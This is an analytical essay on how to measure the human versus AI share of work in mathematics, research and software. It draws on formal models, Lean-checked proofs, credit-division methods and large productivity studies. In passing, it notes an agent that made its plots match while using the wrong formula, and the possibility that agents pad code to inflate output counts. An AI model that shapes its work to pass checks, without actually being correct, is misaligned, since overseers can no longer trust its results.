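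In the benchmark case, AI does a task for a tenth of what a person costs. When AI does half of the tasks, the formulas imply that the laboratory does about 4.5 times as much work as before and employs 2.2 times as many members. The number of members peaks at about 6.5 times the original when AI does 93% of the tasks, then falls. If people must do more than about 7% of the tasks, the number of members never falls. A steep drop in the human share of tasks could therefore come with a large increase in human hours.

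This result depends heavily on the budget. At the peak, the laboratory spends about 15 times as much as it did without AI. If its budget stayed the same, it would employ fewer members from the start, and 9% fewer by the time AI did half of the tasks. Fourie and Liang disagree about team size because Liang's team has a fixed task to finish, so better agents always shrink it, while Fourie's laboratory can keep taking on more work.

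Fourie looked for an effect in 36,186 preprints by 2,279 lead researchers and found no detectable change in the number of authors through 2025. This is a weak test, because few researchers were using agents by then. Even in early 2026, only 20% of the quantitative social scientists in one survey used coding agents regularly. For fields where AI could do all of a team's tasks, such as number theory, Fourie's median forecast is that team size will peak in 2028, provided that researchers eventually hand nearly all of those tasks to AI.

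### Where the assumptions could fail

Liang lists the model's assumptions and what would follow if each one failed. Decisions might not be independent, since one instruction can settle many of them. Novelty might be a matter of degree, so that an agent guesses some decisions correctly 70% of the time. The change between the two regimes would then be more gradual, but effort would still grow with the task.

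The assumption that people know what they want from the start probably understates human effort. Liang's example is a seemingly complete instruction to turn $10,000 into an app that earns $100,000 a year. The person giving it might still reject an app that is legally dubious or would collapse after six months, and might not think of either objection until the agent proposed such an app. If larger projects raise more of these objections, nobody can write them all down in advance. I think this is the most convincing reason to expect human effort to keep growing with the work.

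The model would be most wrong if the agent learned during the task. Suppose it learned from every answer, so that its chance of needing the person's input was 1 at the first decision, one half at the second, one third at the third and so on. The person would then settle about 7 decisions in a task of 1,000 decisions and 10 in a task of 10,000. In March 2026, Liang wrote that no current system learned this way and that such learning was the most likely way for the model to fail.

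Agents do carry more over from one task to the next. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes "skills", often simple text files, in which scientists write down how they like a job done so that an agent can follow their methods next time. Skills lower the novelty fraction of later tasks, which is consistent with the model, but they don't show that human effort grows more slowly than the size of a single task.

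The remaining assumption is that people have to inspect the output. If a computer can check it instead, verification may take a person almost no effort, and the agent can also use the check to correct itself. One of Liang's formulas gives 0.87 units of effort per decision for very novel work that no computer can check, and 0.18 when the check is fully automatic. Liang still expects each decision to take some effort, because a person can know that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

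That reply works only if the person cares how each decision turns out. A mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true may accept any valid proof, and then has nothing to specify beyond the theorem, even if every step is new to mathematics. In the model, "novel" means that the agent can't predict what the person wants, not that nobody has done it before. Liang accepts that effort need not grow when the goal is completely specified and a machine can check the result, but thinks such work is rarer than people assume.

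### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics in 2026 is a good test of this exception. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians mostly write such proofs in Lean, a programming language whose core program, the kernel, checks every step.

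In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days turning the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem, though they sometimes commented on priorities, for example that a step "sounds high priority". The proof uses 29,511 intermediate theorems. Lean rejected faulty proofs as they came up, so errors did not accumulate. Without any checking, even 99% accuracy on each theorem would have left practically no chance of a proof without errors. Agents also usually checked whether a statement was true before others tried to prove it, and caught several false ones early.

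The agents also built up a shared store of theorems that they could search and reuse. Earlier attempts without it had failed because the agents lost track of the project. Building the store was a kind of learning during the task, but the agents were learning mathematics. They had little to learn about what the people wanted, since that could be stated in one line.

The Fermat result is compatible with Liang's model, which predicts that routine work with an automatic check needs hardly any human effort. The agents had a published proof to follow, and people had already put decades of work into that proof and into Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. New mathematics is a harder test because there is no published proof to follow.

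In one case, people spent more effort on a result after Claude had found it than on telling Claude how to find it. An Anthropic employee's request led Claude to a new result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, though not to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 other agents vet its approaches, while the people involved did little more than encourage it. Two Anthropic mathematicians then examined the work to understand it and relate it to earlier results.

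The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November took more guidance. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with Claude for months. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, contrasts this with OpenAI's October release of mathematical results, most of which came from a single prompt. The comparison is rough because the models and problems differ, but it suggests that harder problems may still need more human direction. Proof length explains little of the difference, since the Riemann proof, at 17 million lines, is not much longer than the Fermat proof, for which people provided almost no mathematical guidance.

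Alpöge released the proof on 20 November, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the proof, so no one had to read its 17 million lines. In Liang's terms, the cost of verification per line was close to zero.

People still had to make sure that Lean had proved the right statement. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, shows how easy it is to get the statement wrong. A short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For the Riemann hypothesis, checking the statement was easy because experts had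 already vetted the version in Mathlib.

Checking can be much harder. A recent proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem known for its long proof, rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions that AI wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. A human checker could skip about 98% of the more than 250,000 lines that the file stating the theorem draws on, but the rest is still a lot of work. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the problem is simpler, because the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all.

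The amount of this kind of checking depends much more on how many new definitions a theorem needs than on how long its proof is. This looks like the middle case that Liang's model rules out. A longer proof that uses the same definitions needs no extra human checking, while a theorem in a new area may need a good deal. Mathematicians can also reuse definitions once someone has checked them, which is one reason to build the shared library carefully. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that rushing to formalize everything could do lasting damage.

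Some of the human effort has moved into the proof checkers. AI agents are good at finding faults in Lean's kernel, so its developers have been adding new kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one that Claude wrote and proved consistent under heavy supervision by one person. Most of that supervision doesn't have to be repeated for each new proof, and every later proof benefits from it, including the Riemann proof. This is a counterexample to Liang's claim that people need experience in proportion to the work before they can trust what they don't inspect. Ordinary papers benefit too. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) links to instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own results.

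Understanding the proofs has not become easy in the same way. Alpöge released no human-readable paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the machine checks finished without errors on 21 November. A day later, a guide that Rubinstein wrote with three AI systems had reached 265 pages, but it still reduced the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it did not prove. Rubinstein also checked a version of the proof from 25 November that has only about 76,000 lines. If E counts lines, the measured size of the same theorem fell by a factor of more than 200 in five days, so it isn't clear how large the task was.

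Whether human effort kept pace with the work here depends on the goal. If the goal was to find out whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, people directed the search for months and hardly had to check the result. Most of the human effort is probably still to come if the goal was to give mathematicians ideas they can use, although AI may help with that too. Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's work on one such system, expects "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

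Few other fields have anything like Lean, and Google DeepMind thinks the gap between proposing ideas and validating them is widening in most of science. In one search for drugs against liver scarring, its AI agent suggested three candidates and a researcher chose two. Two of the agent's candidates worked in tests on live human liver cells and neither of the researcher's did, but someone still had to run the tests.

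Software is in between. A computer can run thousands of tests on a program in minutes, but people have to decide what the tests should require, and someone usually has to review the code before merging it. Schwartz's agent could make its plots match while using the wrong formula because no automatic check covered the physics. For most software, nobody has written a specification as complete as Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and writing one could take much of the effort that an automatic check would save.

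## The case that joint work has no percentage split

Tian and Narayanan, who study AI-assisted research in information theory, think a percentage split between human and AI work is extremely difficult to quantify, and also unnecessary. They doubt that the person's part can be told apart from the AI's. People who expect the human share to vanish and people who expect human effort to keep pace with the work both assume that it can.

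Joint work is hard to split into percentages because the contributions depend on one another. A person may reduce a hard problem to a simpler one, an AI may prove a lemma (an intermediate result) about the simpler problem, and the person may then use the lemma to finish the proof. The proof needs both the reduction and the lemma, and the AI would have had no lemma to prove if the person had not reduced the problem first.

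In one of their cases, which closely follows this pattern, the mathematicians Durcik, Fraccaroli and Roos wanted to prove an inequality about noisy communication channels. They reduced it to an inequality in three real numbers, and GPT models contributed substantially to proving the reduced inequality through long discussions with them. One reader might credit the models with the key step, while another might credit the mathematicians with finding a problem small enough for the models to help with.

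Whether a percentage is necessary depends on what it is for. Tian and Narayanan want readers to see how a result came about so that they can check it and build on it, and a description is more useful for that than a number. A manager deciding how many people to hire does need a number, though it doesn't have to be a share of the credit.

### What the authors would disclose instead

Tian and Narayanan propose that researchers report AI's role at each stage of a project. Two of their five scales cover verification, because checking an argument is different from checking a computation.

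| Stage | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | F-0: people posed the problem | F-2: AI identified the question and explained why it matters |
| Solution | S-0: a direct prompt, perhaps with brief follow-ups | S-2: an automated loop with tools, evaluators or several agents |
| Checking the argument | A-0: nobody has checked all the essential reasoning | A-3: a proof assistant such as Lean has checked it |
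| Checking the computation | N-0: the proof does not depend on any computation | N-3: someone has independently repeated the computation or formally verified its checker |
| Articulation | T-0: AI produced the final text | T-2: people built or substantially reorganized the final text |

The levels can't be added into a score, because F-2 means AI did more, T-2 means people did more, and the A and N levels describe how well someone checked the result, whoever produced it.

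The channel inequality is rated F-0, S-1, A-3, N-3 and T-2. S-1 means that people and AI worked through the problem in a sustained exchange. Papailiopoulos's approximation of the capacity of another kind of channel is also F-0, because he posed the question, but agents developed the arguments, reviewed one another's proofs and drafted the paper. He said he did not fully understand the proof. Tian and Narayanan rate this work S-2, A-0, N-2 and T-0. The two profiles show how much the human role differed without anyone having to estimate it as a percentage.

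They would also describe the main parts of a paper separately when those parts were produced in different ways. In a paper by Mahdavifar and Beirami, AI systems produced the proof of one theorem under the authors' high-level direction. For an extension of the theorem, the authors chose the constructions and interpreted the evidence themselves. A short lemma can also deserve a prominent mention if it removed the main obstacle.

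All 24 entries in the comparison are F-0. For 11 of them, the public accounts are not detailed enough to show how the researchers used AI to find the solution. Descriptions may be better than percentages, but they require authors to write down what happened.

### Contributions that add up to 180%

If each party's share of joint work is measured by what would be lost without them, the shares can add up to more than 100%. Suppose a person working alone produces something worth 20, an AI working alone produces nothing of value, and the two together produce something worth 100. Taking away the AI loses 80, so the AI seems responsible for 80% of the result. Taking away the person loses all 100, so the person seems responsible for 100%, and the two shares add up to 180%.

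The extra 80 comes from counting the same value twice. The person could have produced 20 alone, but the other 80 required both the person and the AI, so it is lost if either is removed.

The best-known way to divide credit for joint work is the Shapley value. *Compositional RL* (2026) uses it to measure how much a language model adds to a team of models, and explains how to calculate it. Members join the team one at a time, and each member's share is the average amount it adds on joining, taken over every possible joining order.

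| Order of joining | The person adds | The AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Person, then AI | 20 | 80 |
| AI, then person | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 60 | 40 |

For n contributors, where v(S) is the value that a group S produces, contributor i receives

the sum, over every group S without i, of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which the members of S, and no one else, join before i. With two contributors, this fraction is always one half.

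Shapley proved in 1953 that his rule for dividing credit, now called the Shapley value, is the only one with four properties. The shares add up to the whole, interchangeable contributors get equal credit, a contributor who never adds anything gets none, and each contributor's credit for two results together is the sum of their credit for each. In *It Pays to Brag?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) think the last property is harder to defend than the others, because the results may depend on one another.

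This calculation does produce a percentage split, 60–40 in the person's favor. But it uses only the value of what each group could produce, not the hours spent. If a faster agent halved the person's hours and the result was still worth 100, the person would still get 60%.

The split can also change when the person does exactly the same work. If a later AI could produce something worth 50 alone and the joint result was still worth 100, the person's share would fall from 60% to 35%. This drop may be close to what people fear when they ask whether they are becoming less important, but it reflects how replaceable they are rather than how much they do.

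The split also depends on who counts as a contributor. Suppose the AI is two systems, one that writes and one that checks, and neither adds anything without the other. The 80 is then divided three ways, and the person's share drops from 60% to about 47%. If there are instead two people who can do nothing without each other, the human share rises to about 73%, even though the work is the same in every case. An agent setup may include dozens of copies of one model, and the mathematics doesn't determine whether to count them as one contributor or dozens.

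Doron-Arad and Mossel show that fair credit can also reward the wrong choice. Suppose an engineer can build a feature by hand, worth 30, and receive all the credit. She could instead build a version worth 100 with an agent. The agent would have reached 80 without her, and she could have built none of that version alone. Her Shapley share of the better version is only 10, so she gets more credit for building the worse one.

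They prove that the conflict can arise under any rule that hands out all the credit, gives none to people who contributed nothing, and doesn't give extra credit for overlapping contributions. In the worst case, the choice that is best for the creator is worth almost nothing compared with the alternative. Dropping the overlap condition makes it possible to avoid the conflict, for example by dividing credit equally among everyone who could have contributed by some route. The engineer would then get 15 for the handmade version and 50 for the better one, but an equal split doesn't show who did more.

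### A percentage from information theory

*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to calculate a human percentage. It estimates how much of the information in a text comes from what the person gave the AI.

Information here means surprise. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and a word with a probability of one in eight carries three bits of information, because it takes three halvings to get from certainty to one in eight. Adding up the bits for every word gives the information in the whole text. The calculation is then repeated with the person's input in front of the text. If the input makes the text easier to predict, the number of bits falls, and the fall is the part that the person supplied:

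human contribution = (bits without the input − bits with the input) / bits without the input.

The numerator is the mutual information between the input and the output. If a text has 400 bits of information without the input and 280 bits given the input, the human contribution is 120 out of 400, or 30%. If the person had supplied a nearly finished draft for the AI to polish, the text might have only 40 bits given that draft, and the human contribution would be 90%.

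Xie and colleagues make clear what their percentage measures. Their measure also distinguishes texts with different amounts of human input in several kinds of creative writing, which could help someone judge how original a text is. This result is less useful for deciding whether the measure matches what people ordinarily mean by contribution, because the annotators worked from the paper's own definition.

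The results also show that the measured human contribution can fall while the person's effort stays the same. It falls when the AI writes a longer text from the same title. For example, a title that accounts for 40 bits makes up 20% of a 200-bit text but only 5% of an 800-bit one. It also falls at a higher temperature, a setting that makes the model choose unlikely words more often, because those words add information that the person's input doesn't explain.

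A short but decisive instruction scores low for a similar reason. An input can't supply more information about the output than the input itself contains. Choosing between two equally likely options supplies at most one bit, even if one option leads to a correct proof and the other to a worthless one. Schwartz told Claude in two sentences what to do about the wrong formula in his physics paper. If those sentences contained 100 bits and the paper contained 20,000, they could account for at most 0.5% of it, even though all the later calculations depended on them. The measure would also leave out the hours he spent finding the error.

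Counting bits can also overstate the human share. Someone who pastes in 1,000 random digits and asks for a neat table has supplied more than 3,300 bits, because nobody can predict random digits. The AI adds only the layout, so the measured human share is close to 100%, even if the digits are useless.

The measure also doesn't record where the person got the input. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) points out that a person may write every sentence of a piece whose central angle came from an AI, while another person may have an AI write most of the text to a plan they had already made. If the first person got the angle from one chatbot and typed it into another, the measure would count the angle as human.

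Ye describes a study by Kim and colleagues that breaks a shared goal into requirements and traces through the conversation which side influenced each one, directly or indirectly. The findings suggest that AI has little influence on the overall direction but more on the smaller requirements and decisions, and that users don't always notice this influence. This approach is more informative than a score for the finished text, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give small decisions relative to large ones.

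### When AI changes what people work on

Even if everyone agreed on how to divide a single piece of work, a percentage for a whole company or year would still be hard to interpret, because people do different work once they have AI. A reader of Redwood Research called "fraction of work done by AIs" relatively useless for this reason. A company where AI does 80% of the work may be doing many things it would never have tried without AI, so the remaining 20% can't be compared with the 100% that people did before.

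METR (2026) gives a numerical example of the difference in a note about uplift, which is how many times more productive AI makes someone. An engineer divides an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests. Before AI, a document takes one hour and a pull request takes five. AI cuts the pull request to one hour and doesn't help with documents. She still spends four hours a day on each kind of work, so she still writes four documents but now finishes four pull requests instead of 0.8.

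The engineer works eight hours a day with or without AI. Her old day's work would now take 4.8 hours, so by that comparison AI has replaced 40% of the labour. The share rises to 67% if we start from her new day's work, which would have taken 24 hours without AI. Both figures are correct for the same engineer on the same day.

METR's figures for the example are an uplift of 67% on the old tasks and 200% on the new ones. The uplift in value is 124%, between the two, if the value of her day is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the model behind this ordering. The model assumes that people divide a fixed amount of time between tasks to get the most value from it. METR warns that the order could reverse if people misjudge how much AI helps them, which they often do.

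A "Cadillac task" is METR's term for a task that someone does only because AI has made it quick, and that is worth much less than the time it would have taken without AI. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, gives examples from the organization's own work, including building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check.

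Kwa estimates that most people at METR get less than a 25-fold speed-up on this sort of code. At that rate, a tool that would have taken 25 hours takes one, so it is worth making even if its value is only that of an hour of ordinary work. Counting it as 25 hours of labour replaced could therefore overstate its value by a factor of 25.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* adds that it is unclear how to count the time people spend learning enough about a project to tell the AI what to do. Redwood prefers to ask how much faster everyone at a company would have to work, without AI, for the company to be just as well off. This avoids dividing the work between people and AI, but the same reader pointed out that it doesn't entirely avoid the problem that AI changes which tasks people do. Very fast people without AI would still write less code than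 people with AI do, and would spend more of their time on other things. But a company could value two quite different sets of work equally, so the question still has an answer, even if nobody can observe it directly.

### What can still be counted

These objections don't apply to hours and money, because people and AI use them up separately. If a project took 20 hours of someone's time and $500 of AI use, the person still spent 20 hours, however essential the AI was. One can add up the hours or the spending and take a percentage without counting anything twice. The value of the result may not divide this way, since most of it may exist only because both took part.

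Labour replaced can also still be measured if joint work has no percentage split, because calculating it doesn't require dividing credit for the result. But the 40% and 67% in METR's example show that the figure means little without specifying which tasks it covers, and comparing it over several years requires a fixed list of tasks.

We can often say who led a task, at least when it is small enough for one side to have made the main decisions. Ye would record what the AI did, such as editing the language, proposing alternatives, planning the work or recommending a decision. Ye would also ask whether someone can explain and defend each important judgment. A peer reviewer who submits an AI's objection without being able to evaluate it has not led that part of the review, even if the reviewer typed every word. When neither side clearly led, it is better to describe the task as "shared" than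 to assign a figure of 50%.

A single share of the credit for joint work cannot be measured. A company that pays bonuses, or a committee that awards a prize, may still have to divide credit, and it can use the Shapley value, equal shares or some other rule. That choice is a judgment about what is fair, and another company could reasonably choose differently for the same work.

This view is compatible with a shrinking human role. If AI began to choose the research questions in a field where people had always chosen them, and to write the papers as well, the entries would move from F-0 towards F-2 and from T-2 towards T-0. That would be good evidence that people were doing less of the research, even without a percentage.

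It would depend on honest reporting, though. Tian and Narayanan wonder whether authors would be willing to disclose that an AI had come up with their question. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists widely used AI for drafting and translation but were often reluctant to discuss it with colleagues because it could make them look lazy or less credible. If researchers feel the same way, their disclosures will overstate the human role.

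## Whether more AI-written code becomes more finished software

If AI is taking over software work, the extra code should lead to more finished software, but if Liang is right that people have to decide and check more as the work grows, much of that code should be held up before release. Two large economic studies from 2026 help test this because they measure output at several stages of production.

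A developer or an agent writes lines of code in one or more files, then saves related changes as a commit. One or more commits make up a pull request, which colleagues review before merging. From time to time, a project packages its merged code as a numbered release, which people may or may not use.

### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured output at most of these stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining their public activity with Microsoft's confidential records of who used its tools. The paper compared three generations of tools: autocomplete as it existed in 2022, agents that edit files while the developer supervises, and agents that work alone and return a pull request.

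For each developer who adopted a tool, they found a similarly active one who had opened a pull request at the same point a year earlier. They didn't use current non-adopters because some might have been using AI privately. They then compared how much each developer's weekly output had changed from its average over the previous 11 weeks. The figures below are for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial experimenting had passed.

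| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Agents alongside the developer | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – |

The last column counts only what the agents submitted themselves. These agents increased pull requests more than commits, probably because they are built to deliver pull requests. Otherwise, the gains mostly shrink from one stage to the next. With agents that work alongside the developer, lines of code rose 741%, but releases rose only 20%.

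The 741% is an average of each developer's percentage increase, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as one who goes from 100 to 200. With the same agents, commits rose by 217% among the quarter of developers who had been least active and by 62% among the quarter who had been most active. The total amount of code therefore probably rose by much less than 741%.

The paper's summary figures add the three generations together, which gives a rise of about 180% in commits and 30% in releases. Only the commit figure includes agents that work alone, because those agents cannot publish a release. Without them, commits rise by 145%, which is still much more than the rise in releases.

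Demirer and colleagues accept that agents could inflate the counts of lines and files by padding their code, but padding can't easily explain why pull requests rose by 65% and releases by only 20%. The drop from 65% to 20% is therefore better evidence of a bottleneck than the larger, earlier drop from 741%.

Counting releases, by contrast, can understate output. A project that releases monthly publishes twelve updates a year, however much each one contains. If lines rise 8.4-fold and releases 1.2-fold, the average release contains about seven times as many changed lines. A lot of that may be padding, but some of it is probably features that a count of releases misses. The release figures also cover only developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, and most had not.

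People may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would make any tool look useful. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison for Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Its adopters' commits settled 23% above their old level. Even if that whole increase came from timing, most of the 109% gain with agents would remain.

### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

The paper summarizes the shrinkage as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This elasticity measures how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, extra code is useless without extra human effort, just as extra bicycle frames are useless without extra wheels, and 0.25 is fairly close to this case. At one, doubling the code while human effort stays fixed always raises output by the same percentage. Between zero and one, each doubling of code helps less than the last, and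 eventually more code adds almost nothing.

To estimate it, Demirer and colleagues assumed that each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with effort at that stage, and that this effort does not change. If the previous stage produces G times as much as before, the next one produces

[θ × G^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ) times as much, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity, and θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when the stage before produces 1% more, starting from the situation without AI. Autocomplete helps only with writing lines, so they started from its observed effect on lines, a 3.28-fold rise. They then looked for the values of θ and σ that best reproduced the gains at the five later stages. The best fit was a θ of about 0.75 and a σ of about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. For files, the formula gives

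[0.75 × 3.28^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3) ≈ 1.54,

or a 54% rise. Putting 1.54 back into the formula gives the prediction for commits, and so on.

| Stage | Predicted with autocomplete | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Files | +54% | +51% |
| Commits | +30% | +36% |
| Pull requests | +19% | +11% |
| Projects | +13% | +14% |
| Releases | +9% | +10% |

The fit is good, but a model with two adjustable numbers can fit five declining percentages fairly easily. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized and the exercise suggestive. The estimate also comes entirely from autocomplete in 2022 and doesn't cover agents, although they present it in the abstract as the elasticity between AI and human effort in general.

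The formula limits the possible gain, much as Amdahl's law does. With these values, a tool that produced unlimited lines of code but helped with nothing else would raise releases by only about 9.5%. Agents that work alongside the developer raised releases by 20%, so they must have helped at later stages too. Demirer and colleagues reach the same conclusion because files, commits and pull requests all rose far more than the autocomplete model predicts. By 2025, human work was therefore already less of a bottleneck than it had been with autocomplete.

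Releases rose by 29% among adopters of Claude Code, but hardly at all among adopters of GitHub's supervised agent or OpenAI's Codex. The estimates for individual tools are imprecise, and the difference may arise because Claude Code attracted developers who were better at using agents.

### Whether people use the new software

Demirer and colleagues also counted new programs in app stores. Apple's store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New browser extensions for Chrome rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. The increase was smaller in Google's Android store, and there was no increase on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

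Total use, measured by the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, did not rise with the number of apps. It was roughly flat for Apple and Android and continued an earlier fall for Chrome. The share of new Apple apps that got fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

The paper also concludes that the extra apps are not giving people software that suits them better, which seems too strong. If the number of new Apple apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%, the number with at least ten ratings would still grow by a third, from 8,400 to 11,200. More apps would have found a small audience, and some of their users might have switched from something worse.

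Flat use is also weak evidence about how much finished software AI produces. People have limited time for apps, and a good new one can go unnoticed in a crowded store. Demirer and colleagues say they can't distinguish these explanations from poor quality. App stores also leave out software that companies build for themselves and small tools that people have agents make for their own use.

### Review inside companies

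Demirer and colleagues counted the pull requests developers opened, then counted projects and releases. They inferred the human bottleneck from the gap between these counts, without measuring how long reviewers took or what they rejected. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examines review directly. It uses data from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams, on about 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes, task records and calendar entries.

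Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted later or not at all. The comparison is fair if these firms would otherwise have developed in similar ways. They argue that this is plausible because buying such a tool involves legal approval, security checks and a pilot, and how long these take has little to do with a firm's growth. Still, a firm about to expand might have hurried the process.

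| Outcome after a firm adopts | AI assistants | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant; more than 12% ruled out |

These gains are much smaller than those on GitHub, partly because a firm counts as an adopter even if many of its engineers never open the tool.

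Chen and Stratton measured finished work with records from Jira, a program for tracking tasks. A team closes a task once the code is running in the product, and closes an "epic" once a whole project or feature is complete. If agents had led teams to combine small tasks into bigger ones, the number of closed tasks would understate the gain. To check, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no sign that tasks had grown.

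The result is consistent with no gain in finished work or with a gain of up to 12%, about half the rise in pull requests. It rules out the possibility that finished work rose as fast as code.

Review seems to account for much of the difference. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. The increase in revisions suggests that reviewers had lower-quality code to review, as well as more of it. Part of the effect could come from the size of the changes. Earlier Jellyfish research found that AI-assisted pull requests contain 18% more code on average, and longer changes give reviewers more to comment on.

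### Whether the bottleneck will last

These findings could mean that human review will always limit what AI can add. They could also mean that firms needed more time to adapt, or that the agents were not yet good enough for people to check their work less.

Claude Opus 4.5, which many programmers regarded as a big step forward, came out on 24 November 2025, and the existing studies cover only a short period after it. Demirer and colleagues measured the effects of agents only through December 2025, although their app store data run to May 2026. Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026. Among the earliest adopters of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out, so a later study might well find larger effects on software releases too. Eastwood's article for MIT, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, reports that the researchers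 expect better AI to be able to address the bottlenecks.

Firms also seemed not to have adapted yet. Jellyfish suggests that many were giving AI low-risk work, such as old bugs, rather than features that customers were waiting for. Engineers may also have used the time they saved for testing or for tidying up old code, which doesn't complete extra features. Jellyfish sells tools for diagnosing such problems, so it has a reason to think firms need them, but its explanations are plausible.

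The best later evidence comes from one software company that did adapt. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The paper attributes a gain of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI but does not establish how much of the rest AI caused. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

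Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The company mostly dealt with this by giving reviews to AI.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

This differs greatly from the findings of Jellyfish's earlier *The Real Impact of AI Code Review Agents*, which analyzed firms that had begun using AI reviewers. At the average firm, AI reviewers took part in only 22% of reviews, and only about 18% of their reviews led to a change in the code.

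The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. It would probably have risen if human review had been catching serious faults that AI review missed. This is encouraging, but He and colleagues point out that the measure misses faults nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. Faults may also take longer to notice if fewer people read the code.

Human review still slowed work where it remained. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others by the same author, after adjusting for size. Toward the end of the period, the company began approving some changes automatically after an AI review. So the limit was partly the company's own rule about who had to approve code, which it could change.

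He and colleagues did not measure whether customers got more finished software, so their study can't show that removing the queue for review closed the gap that Chen and Stratton found. They did find that developers opened about twice as many pull requests for new features, which is the kind of work that could lead to more finished software. But deciding which features are worth building could become the next bottleneck.

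Pull request counts can be a misleading measure of output. In a smaller comparison, Jellyfish looked at 18 of its own developers who used an AI reviewer and 54 who did not, between January and March 2026. The users completed about twice as many pull requests each (38 versus 18) but changed fewer lines (about 10,000 versus 27,000), because their pull requests averaged 268 lines and the others' 1,481. The users may have been working in smaller steps or on different things, and Jellyfish concedes that the two groups may have differed from the start.

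On balance, the evidence that human review will limit output in the long term is weak. Firms were reviewing agents' code under rules made for human-written code, and at least one firm moved much of its review to AI within months without an obvious drop in quality. There is better reason to think that some step after coding will keep limiting output for a while, even if it isn't review.

### What the results imply about the human share

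Neither of the two large studies measures the human share of effort. Demirer and colleagues did not observe how many hours developers worked, and Chen and Stratton's main results concern output and jobs, not how tasks were divided between people and AI. With some assumptions, both studies can still provide rough limits on how much labour AI replaced.

If a developer's output rose by the GitHub averages for agents that work alongside people, and her hours stayed the same, she would change 8.4 times as many lines, so each line would take 88% less of her time. Each pull request would take 40% less, and each release only 17% less, because she would publish 1.2 times as many. If AI had replaced 80% of the labour behind each release, she could have published five times as many. The 17% would be too low if she worked fewer hours or put more into each release. But the 88% measures only the stage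 where AI helps most, not the share of software development that AI has taken over.

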